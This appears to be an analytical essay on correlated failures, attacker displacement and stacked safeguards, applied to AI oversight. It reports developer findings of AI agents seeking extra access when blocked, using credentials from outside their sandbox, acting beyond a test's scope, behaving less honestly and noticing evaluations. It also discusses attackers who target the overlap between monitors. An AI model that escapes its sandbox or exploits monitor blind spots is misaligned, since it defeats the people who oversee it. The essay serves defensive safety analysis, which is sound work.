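Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across runs, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks including science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and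 tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, more of AI risk is additive than people worried about planned subversion might assume. The evidence for this is indirect. They tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and they counted errors without weighting them by damage, so a small share of consistent errors could still cause most of the harm. They also didn't test whether an agent that failed on one route would have failed on another, and the product formula requires that information.

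### One cause behind several routes

Bias here means a shared cause. If every copy of a model has the same flawed goal, the copies can fail on several routes for the same reason, even if they never communicate. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the model has such a goal. If it does, attacks through routes A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15. If it doesn't, nothing goes wrong. The average success rates are still 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and each route still gets one trial, but the value of each fix changes a lot.

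| | Independent failures | Shared flawed goal | Completely nested failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with all routes open | 0.468 | 0.322 | 0.30 |
| Value of closing A | 0.228 | 0.102 | 0.10 |
| Value of closing B | 0.133 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Value of closing C | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0 |

The total risk is lower when the failures come from the same flawed goal, because they tend to occur in the same cases. Each fix also removes less of the risk, since another route has usually failed as well. Closing B removes 28% of the risk if the failures are independent, but only about 5% if they come from the same flawed goal.

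In the last column, route A fails whenever B does, and B fails whenever C does. Stamatelatos and colleagues show that when two failures are linked this way, the chance that at least one happens is the larger of their two probabilities. The values are the same as those against an attacker who picks the best route, although no one chooses a route here.

A shared cause matters less if the losses are separate and add up. The expected number of failures is still 0.55, and closing A still prevents 0.30 of them on average. The failures come in clusters, with none in two-thirds of cases and an average of 1.65 in the remaining third. For a harm that can happen only once, or one that gets much worse when several things fail together, the calculation has to include the clustering.

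*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that risk models often leave out this kind of statistical dependence between causes. Each route's average success rate would be the same in all three columns, so an operator also needs to know which failures happen together and in which versions of a model. If the operator found and corrected the flawed goal, the risk would fall by the full 0.322 with every route still open, more than three times the reduction from closing A.

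## How much of the attack moves to the routes left open?

In the weakest-link model, every attacker who loses route A moves to the next-best route, whereas in the additive model none do. Criminologists call this movement displacement, and they have measured it in enough real cases to show that it is often partial.

Suppose that all attacks on the three-route system used A. After the company closes A, a share *d* of them moves to B and the rest stop. The expected loss per original attack falls from 0.30 to 0.20*d*, so closing A gains

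*V* = 0.30 − 0.20*d*.

The gain is 0.30 with no displacement and 0.10 with full displacement. If successes on the two routes do different amounts of damage, *H*_A and *H*_B, the general form is

*V* = *p*_A *H*_A − *d* *p*_B *H*_B.

| Share displaced | Attackers move to B | B already closed, so they move to C | They move to B, where a success does three times the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
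| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

If C is the only alternative, the company hardly needs to know *d*, because attacks that move there rarely succeed. In the earlier example of a more valuable database behind B, closing A does more harm than good if more than half of the attackers move.

Crime statistics usually record losses or successful crimes rather than attempts, so they don't give *d* directly. If every attack moved from A to B, losses on B would rise by only two-thirds of the fall on A, because B works less often. A bigger difficulty is that losses on B might have risen anyway.

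### British card fraud after chip and PIN

Between 2003 and 2006, British banks rolled out payment cards with a chip and asked customers to enter a PIN in shops instead of signing. This made it much harder to use a stolen or copied card in a British shop, but did almost nothing to protect purchases by phone, post or internet, where nobody reads the chip. The Register (2005) published the banking industry's loss figures for 2004, and PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) gives the figures for 2006 to 2010.

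| Losses on UK cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, internet and mail order | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| Cards stolen in the post | about 72 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Total | 504 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 |

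(The 2004 figure for cards stolen in the post is what remains of the total after subtracting the other categories.)

Chip and PIN reduced card fraud where it applied. Fraud losses at UK retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. Total card fraud losses were 15% below their 2004 level in 2006, but 21% above it by 2008. Card spending had grown too, and The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that losses fell from 0.14% of spending in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008.

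Some of the fraud moved abroad. Losses on UK cards in other countries rose from £117.1 million in 2006 to £230.1 million in 2008, because criminals could still use copied cards where shops and cash machines didn't check the chip. These losses fell to £93.9 million by 2010, as more countries adopted chips. The fix had also made copying cards more rewarding, because customers now typed their PINs in shops as well as at cash machines, which gave thieves more chances to steal a PIN along with the card's details. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that closing A doesn't make any other route easier.

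It is much harder to say how much of the growth in phone, internet and mail-order fraud was displacement. This fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, but it had already grown by 24% in 2004, which the industry attributed to more businesses selling remotely. If it had kept growing at 24% a year, it would have reached about £357 million in 2008, which is more than the actual total, so none of the growth would need to be displacement. If it had grown only as fast as total card spending, which rose by about 40%, it would have reached about £211 million, and displacement would account for the remaining £117 million or so. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the rollout had begun by 2004, so the 24% may already include some displacement, and online shopping probably grew faster than card spending as a whole.

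The result of a simple before-and-after comparison also depends on when it ends. Between 2004 and 2006, the fraud categories that grew gained 45% as much as the others lost. The figure is 187% if the comparison ends in 2008 and 36% if it ends in 2010. Fraudsters needed time to exploit the remaining routes, and then banks and retailers responded with better fraud detection and extra checks on online purchases. An operator who measured displacement only two years after the fix would have missed the later increase.

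In the longer run, counterfeit losses fell to £8.7 million by 2020, according to Statista, while remote purchase fraud was over £470 million in 2019, according to UK Finance's *EMV 3DS*. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* gives a possible reason why the remote route stayed open so long. Remote fraud mostly cost many merchants a little each, whereas fraud in shops was more likely to cost the banks, which were fewer and more influential. The banks had a reason to spend £1–2 billion on chip and PIN, but no single merchant had a similar reason to fix online payments.

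The same pattern appeared in other countries. Fortune (2015) reported that fraud committed without the physical card rose by 40% to 100% in the three years after chip cards arrived in Australia, Canada and the UK. These figures have the same weakness as the British ones, because online shopping was growing in all three countries.

### Metal detectors and other hostage-taking

Airports in the United States began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, after a wave of hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether terrorists had switched to other attacks. They used quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist incident from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model let the count for each type depend on earlier counts for every type, then estimated how each count changed when a new policy began. They could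 therefore look for a fall in one type of attack and a rise in another at the same time.

Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Enders and Sandler similarly found that after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell while assassinations of officials outside them increased.

This fits the idea that hijackers want publicity or concessions, which they can also get by taking hostages elsewhere. The study doesn't give a value for *d*, because it counted incidents, and an assassination does different damage from a hijacking that ends with everybody released. Some of the fall in hijackings may also be due to the February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers, which removed a popular destination within weeks of the new screening.

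### When nearby crime falls too

People looked for displacement in fraud and terrorism because they suspected it. Reviews of ordinary crime prevention are more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better lighting, cameras and locks. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or target. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had added protection, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

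The 26% is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared, and it doesn't measure how much crime moved in each. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved nearby, and in these the displaced crime was usually smaller. In terms of the three-route example, most of these measures kept part of their value.

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about extra policing in high-crime areas. Their review, *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime*, covered 65 studies with 78 tests, and 62 of the tests found a notable reduction in crime or disorder. Where the studies also measured crime in the surrounding streets, it was more likely to fall than to rise.

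Crime near a protected area can fall because offenders don't know where the protection ends, or because the police arrest people who would also have offended in the next street. Closing a route can then prevent more loss than that route would have caused. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks use A and 20 use B, with expected losses of 24 on A and 4 on B. If closing A stops all 80 and also scares off half of the attackers on B, the gain is 26, of which 24 comes from A and 2 from B.

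A large experiment in Bogotá is a reason for caution. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of extra police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, which largely cancelled the direct benefit, although there were signs that murders and rapes fell across the city. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most of the earlier evaluations.

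Many evaluations would also miss displacement to distant places or different kinds of crime, because researchers usually look at the surrounding streets and similar crimes, where they have data. A study that compared British shops before and after chip and PIN, and then checked the shops next door, would have found no displacement even though criminals were using copied cards at foreign cash machines.

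### What makes attackers switch

How much of the attack moves depends heavily on the attacker's motive. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. This made it harder to steal a motorcycle on impulse, since few impulsive thieves carried a helmet. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) found in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* that motorcycle thefts fell by about two-thirds over six years, while car thefts rose only slightly. Many of these thieves had apparently wanted an easy ride home. By contrast, professional fraudsters want money and terrorists want concessions, which they can get in several ways.

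Switching routes also takes effort, and how much depends partly on the skills the new route needs. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and route B succeeds one time in five, so an attempt on B is worth 20 on average. An attacker who loses A will move to B only if the effort of learning and carrying out the new attack, measured in the same units, is less than 20. If that effort varies evenly from 0 to 40 across attackers, half will switch. If the company makes B more laborious and adds 10 to every attacker's effort, only a quarter will switch, and the value of closing A rises from 0.20 to 0.25 even though B's success rate hasn't changed.

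The skills carried over easily in card fraud, because someone who could already copy British cards needed only a way to use them abroad. A motorcycle thief who wanted to steal a car, by contrast, had to know how to get into one and start it.

Attackers can switch only to routes they know about, but they can learn quickly. Böhme and Moore note that British banks correctly expected losses from stolen cards to fall but didn't foresee how fast fraudsters would change tactics. Counterfeit losses fell at first, then rose by 72% between 2006 and 2008, which is consistent with criminals needing time to find out what still worked.

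### What AI agents do when something blocks them

Developers have reported several cases of AI agents getting around obstacles by improper means. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that its Claude Mythos Preview model sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles to finishing a task. During training, these included seeking more access when blocked. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing an unexpected goal of its own. In September 2026, the company reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, also took improper actions to finish users' tasks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

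In a test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security challenge, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and other incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

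These reports show that blocking an agent doesn't always stop it. They don't give a displacement share, and calculating one would also require knowing how often blocked agents gave up or asked for help.

The factors that matter for people suggest that the share of attacks moving to open routes could be high. A blocked agent still has a task to finish, and switching may take only a few more seconds of computing, since the same model can write code, search files and draft a persuasive message. But unlike a fraudster, an agent trying to finish a task can also report the obstacle and stop without losing anything. If developers train it to do this reliably, the share could be close to zero. An AI system working against its operators, however, might stop only until a better opportunity comes along.

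Human displacement rates don't carry over to AI systems. They describe particular groups of people, many of whom give up because of distance, effort or fear of arrest. They are also averages over individuals who react differently, while copies of one model may all react similarly. A model that always looks for another route has a *d* near 1, even if the rate among burglars is low, and *d* may be quite different for the model's successor.

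### Why one lower rate isn't enough

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakens some sandboxes to see whether its models will exploit the weaknesses. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

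*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs such a test. An agent gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The test, Siren, has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. It separately counts how often a model reaches outside, how often it uses what it finds, and how often it does so without a reasonable justification (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The 39% and 3.1% appear to be rates of using what was found. The rate of doing so without a reasonable justification fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

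The newer models did much better on the behaviour that Siren measures. They still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, as Faisal (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, so most of the change was in what they did next. Anthropic isn't certain why they improved, though its researchers think training on boundaries may have helped.

What happened in the other scenarios matters as much as the fall itself. Compared with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 35.9 fewer scenarios out of every hundred. In those, it may have finished the task properly or reported that it was stuck. It may also have taken a different improper shortcut, such as inventing a result. If a share *d* of the 35.9 moved to other shortcuts, the total rate of improper behaviour would be

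3.1% + 35.9% × *d*.

That is 3.1% if nothing moved, 21% if half did and 39% if everything did. The sandbox measure would be 3.1% in all three cases. The comparison is also between two models rather than one model before and after a fix, so the two may differ in many other ways.

Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. There is no evidence that the drop in misuse made the model less honest, but someone who looked only at the sandbox figures would have missed the honesty problem.

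Siren also tests more directly how to keep *d* low. Anthropic told the models which limits applied and asked them to stop and report if they lacked access. This cut how often they reached outside by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Giving a blocked agent an acceptable way to stop therefore looks promising, although these results cover only behaviour involving the sandbox.

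To measure displacement, a developer could run the same model on the same tasks with route A open and then closed, and count attempts on every known route. Suppose in 1,000 runs, closing A stops 300 attempts on it, and attempts on other routes rise from 50 to 200. The displacement share is the 150 extra attempts divided by the 300 stopped, or 0.5. The developer should also count the runs in which the agent stopped and reported the problem, because an agent that makes no further attempts on known routes may instead have found one nobody was watching.

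Models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens even this experiment. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The effect on the model's behaviour is unclear, and cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for giving little or no estimate of its size or direction.

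A rough calculation bounds how much suspicion of a test could have lowered the measured rate. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and never used anything outside the sandbox in those. Its rate in the other scenarios would then be 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it suspected a test in 95% of all the scenarios, the same calculation gives a rate of 62% in the rest. The 43% comes from different tests, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth. A model might stop when blocked if it suspects a test but look for another route in real work, so developers also need to count blocked attempts in ordinary use and track what follows them.

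## What is one more layer worth when layers fail together?

So far, each route has had a single success rate, such as 0.30 for route A. That rate usually depends on several layers of defense, and a company that can't close a route will often add another. The new layer helps only with attacks that the existing layers miss, so its value depends on how often it misses those attacks too.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

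Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the miss rates of two layers, each working alone. The share of attacks that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is what gets through both layers if they fail independently. The second term adjusts for overlap in their misses. Each factor *p*(1 − *p*) under the square root is the variance of one layer's misses, counting a missed attack as 1 and a stopped one as 0. The correlation between the two layers' misses is *ρ* (rho). *ρ* is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks, and negative if an attack that beats one layer is less likely than usual to beat the other.

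If both layers miss 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Reduction from the second layer | Miss rate of the second layer on attacks that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 percentage points | 10% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 5.1 percentage points | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 100% |

If two layers each stop 90% of all attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.43, the second layer stops only about half of the attacks that reach it, because the first has already stopped most of the easy ones. When two layers have the same miss rate, a correlation of *ρ* reduces the second layer's benefit by the fraction *ρ*, here 43%, compared with layers that fail independently.

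When the miss rates differ, the same correlation can mean that a second layer helps much less. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 2%, the correlation can't exceed 0.43. At that value, every attack that beats the stronger layer also beats the weaker one, so the weaker one adds nothing. An operator therefore needs to know both miss rates as well as the correlation.

### Strong partners leave less to gain

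Improving one layer is worth less when the other already catches most attacks. Suppose two layers fail independently and a company cuts the first one's miss rate from 10% to 5%. If the second layer misses half of all attacks, the joint miss rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. If the second misses 10%, the joint rate falls by 0.5 points, and if it misses 1%, by only 0.05. Economists call such improvements substitutes, the opposite of complements such as closing routes A and B.

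Suppose a single monitor guards route A in the three-route system and misses 30% of attacks, which gives the route its success rate of 0.30. The company then adds a second monitor that also misses 30%. Route A's success rate falls to 0.09 if the monitors fail independently and to 0.18 if their failures have a correlation of 0.43, but it stays at 0.30 if they miss the same attacks. The table shows how much the second monitor lowers the risk for the whole system.

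| Attacker | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.43 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best open route | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Takes the best open route, with B already closed | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Tries each route once | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |

Against an attacker who takes the best open route, the correlation matters only above 0.52. Below that, the attacker already prefers B, so a company would gain nothing against this attacker by making its two monitors more independent until it had also dealt with B.

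### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who build redundant equipment often use a simpler number, the beta factor (*β*). It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables its backups too, such as a power cut that stops two pumps. For AI safeguards, the common cause could be a broken log that two monitors both read. If each of *n* layers has a miss rate of *p*, the share of attacks that passes them all is approximately

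*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ.

| Layers, each missing 10% | No common causes | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |

Even if only a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, the risk never falls below 1%, however many such layers the company adds. Adding a layer that the common cause doesn't affect can bring the risk below 1%. With two layers in place, adding a third layer of the same kind lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Adding an unrelated layer that misses half of all attacks instead lowers it by about 0.9 points, even though that layer misses five times as many attacks on its own.

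The beta factor is hard to measure because common-cause failures of good equipment are rare. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, includes a checklist for estimating the factor from a system's design and operation, so the estimate depends partly on expert judgement.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Some software engineers hoped the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

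Researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 test cases. Then they ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

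Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, but several students remembered only one of these when they had to check for such a line. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a single teacher or course can't explain them.

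Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might give different results, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than theory predicted. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports later work showing that better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development process can greatly reduce shared failures. The tenfold excess therefore does not apply to every set of safeguards.

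### Some cases are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they face the same difficult cases. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in 1985. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their model to programs developed with different methods, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains both models.

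The difficulty of a case, *θ*, is the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any particular case, so they both fail with probability *θ*². Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

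Two layers' misses can be correlated even if neither layer influences the other, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose that one attack in five is hard, and each layer independently misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks, or 5% of all attacks, get past both layers. That is five times the 1% that multiplying their miss rates would give, and the correlation between their misses is 0.44.

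The beta factor can produce the same 5% risk for two layers, but it makes a third layer worth much less. If the overlap comes from hard attacks, a third layer halves the risk again, to 2.5%. If it comes from a common cause that disables every layer, *β* is about 0.47 and a third layer lowers the risk only to about 4.7%. A test of two layers can't distinguish these explanations, so an operator also needs to know why the layers failed together.

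Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods can reduce the overlap between failures. The rate at which methods A and B both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose layer A misses half of one fifth of the attacks, layer B misses half of a different fifth, and each stops all the rest. Each layer misses 10%, but no attack in this set passes both, whereas 1% would pass two independent layers.

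*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the code-writing model's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If the rates are 50% and 10%, the checker misses the model's own flaws five times as often as independence predicts. Buying the models from different companies may not prevent this, because both may have learned from the same public code. Fixed-rule code analysers and mathematical proofs can be more independent, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover.

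### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the acceptance tests.

At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The failures came mainly from two of the 15 conditions that each program has to check. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Switching languages often didn't help, as 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed in exactly the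 same cases.

Ron and colleagues then let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they describe as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Without it, the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures.

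Voting helped much less with shared mistakes. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Whether a group failed depended largely on whether two of its members shared a mistake. If more than half of the programs had made the same mistake, voting would have made that kind of failure more common.

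A group of three voting programs fails as soon as two of them fail, whereas an attack on an AI system often has to get past every layer of safeguards. So the experiment is better evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes than of how much protection a second monitor would add.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found shared failures on a much wider range of tasks. They tested 12 mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems, leaving out those too easy or too hard to show differences. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for five programs voting together. This was only 44% of the gain independent failures would have provided, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

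Changing the instructions barely changed which tests the programs failed, while using different models reduced the overlap somewhat. The failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. If monitoring works similarly, an operator who runs the same model twice with different instructions gains little independence, especially on unusual attacks. Writing code and detecting attacks are different tasks, though, so the operator would have to test this on the monitors themselves.

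### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques.

They compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of using it, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
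- Models learn early in training to deceive the people training them.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

For each of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai rated the technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear, based on the literature and their own reasoning. They ran no experiments.

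| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions marked as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI system rates them using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change a model's internal representations | 2 |
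| Iterated amplification | People break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques fit easily into current training methods, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three may give much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, which Dung and Mai consider a problem for every technique except Scientist AI. They recommend more research into combining debate with representation engineering, and more generally into techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each is less reliable on its own.

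The table can help find possible common causes, but it can't show how much risk they create. Suppose that two techniques each fail 10% of the time and share one listed weakness. They fail together about 1.8% of the time if that weakness causes a tenth of each technique's failures, and about 9% of the time if it causes nine-tenths. The table would look the same in either case. Two techniques with no listed weakness in common could also share one that isn't among the seven.

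Some of the individual judgements are uncertain too. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. Cost also differs in kind from the other six problems, because a technique that is too costly for anyone to use adds no layer. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it, so it is better suited to choosing what to test than to estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

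### An attacker who looks for the overlap

A correlation measured on ordinary attacks can mislead, because an adaptive attacker chooses which attacks to use. In the example where one attack in five was hard, the two layers together missed 5% of attacks. An attacker who uses only the hard ones gets past both layers 25% of the time. The layers fail independently on those attacks, so even a correlation of zero doesn't mean the pair is safe.

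Layers that never failed together in testing can also fail together later. Layer A might miss half of one kind of attack, and layer B half of another. An attacker may be able to combine the two kinds into an attack that the tests didn't cover, and it would get past both layers a quarter of the time if they still fail independently. An attacker might also tamper with something both layers depend on. Ghanem points out that anything AI systems share, such as training data, gives an attacker a way to affect all of them at once.

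Operators can make it harder for one attack to beat every layer by using layers that work in different ways. Text that fools a monitor doesn't give an agent a password it lacks, so the attacker has to find a second weakness and may get caught while looking. Operators should also have a red team that knows about all the layers try to beat them together. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results would miss attacks that beat several layers at once.

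### When another layer makes things worse

Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can make equipment less reliable because it has more parts that can fail. Littlewood and colleagues also say that added complexity may cancel the benefit of diverse software. For example, a monitor that reads all of an agent's work may need access to the same sensitive data as the agent, which gives attackers another system to break into. If the monitor lowers an attack's chance of success from 10% to 4.9% but opens a new route that succeeds about 5% of the time, an attacker who tries both routes is about as likely to succeed as before.

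Layers can also make people careless. Suppose that a human reviewer relies on the monitor, while the monitor's developers rely on the reviewer, until each layer misses 19% of attacks instead of 10%. At a correlation of 0.43, the pair then misses about 10%, which is no better than one careful layer. Even if each layer still misses only 10%, an operator who multiplies the two rates will think the pair misses 1% of attacks, when at the same correlation it misses 4.9%. If this mistake persuades the operator to give the agent access to data worth more than twice as much, the expected loss will be higher than with one layer.

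These are reasons to measure a new layer's effect on the whole system, including how staff respond to it, not reasons to avoid adding layers. A weak layer can still be worth having if it catches attacks the other layers miss and takes few resources to run.

### Why some gain usually remains

A second layer with the same miss rate as the first adds nothing only if both miss exactly the same attacks, and experiments with software rarely come close to that. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems that combined several versions of a program were more reliable on average than single programs. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three failed about a tenth as often as single programs on average, despite the faults they shared.

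These averages are much weaker evidence about any particular system. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Spending the same money on one better program, or one better layer, might also have reduced the risk more.

The operator has to test a pair of layers together to learn how many attacks it misses, and this becomes impractical when the claimed miss rate is very low. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. If two layers each miss one attack in a thousand and fail independently, the pair misses one in a million, but confirming this would take about 4.6 million clean tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at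 the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Checking that the pair misses less than 1% of attacks takes only about 460 clean tests, if they are a fair sample of the attacks the system will face.

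## What have tests of stacked AI safeguards found?

Companies that run AI agents often use a gate to check each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate may have several layers, each a set of fixed rules or an AI model acting as a judge. If the layers failed independently, a few mediocre ones would together stop nearly every dangerous action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether they do, using 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a gate should block them.

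The actions included shell commands, database changes and requests for cloud passwords. Yang's rule layer checks the text of an action against 174 patterns. The four judges are ordinary chat models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human.

### Rules and judges miss different actions

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
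|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Claude Haiku and Claude Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge (Claude Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the second judge halved the misses, but a judge whose misses were independent of the first's would have removed about nine-tenths of them. The correlation between the two judges' misses works out to about 0.43. The rules and the judge together did about as well as independent layers would have.

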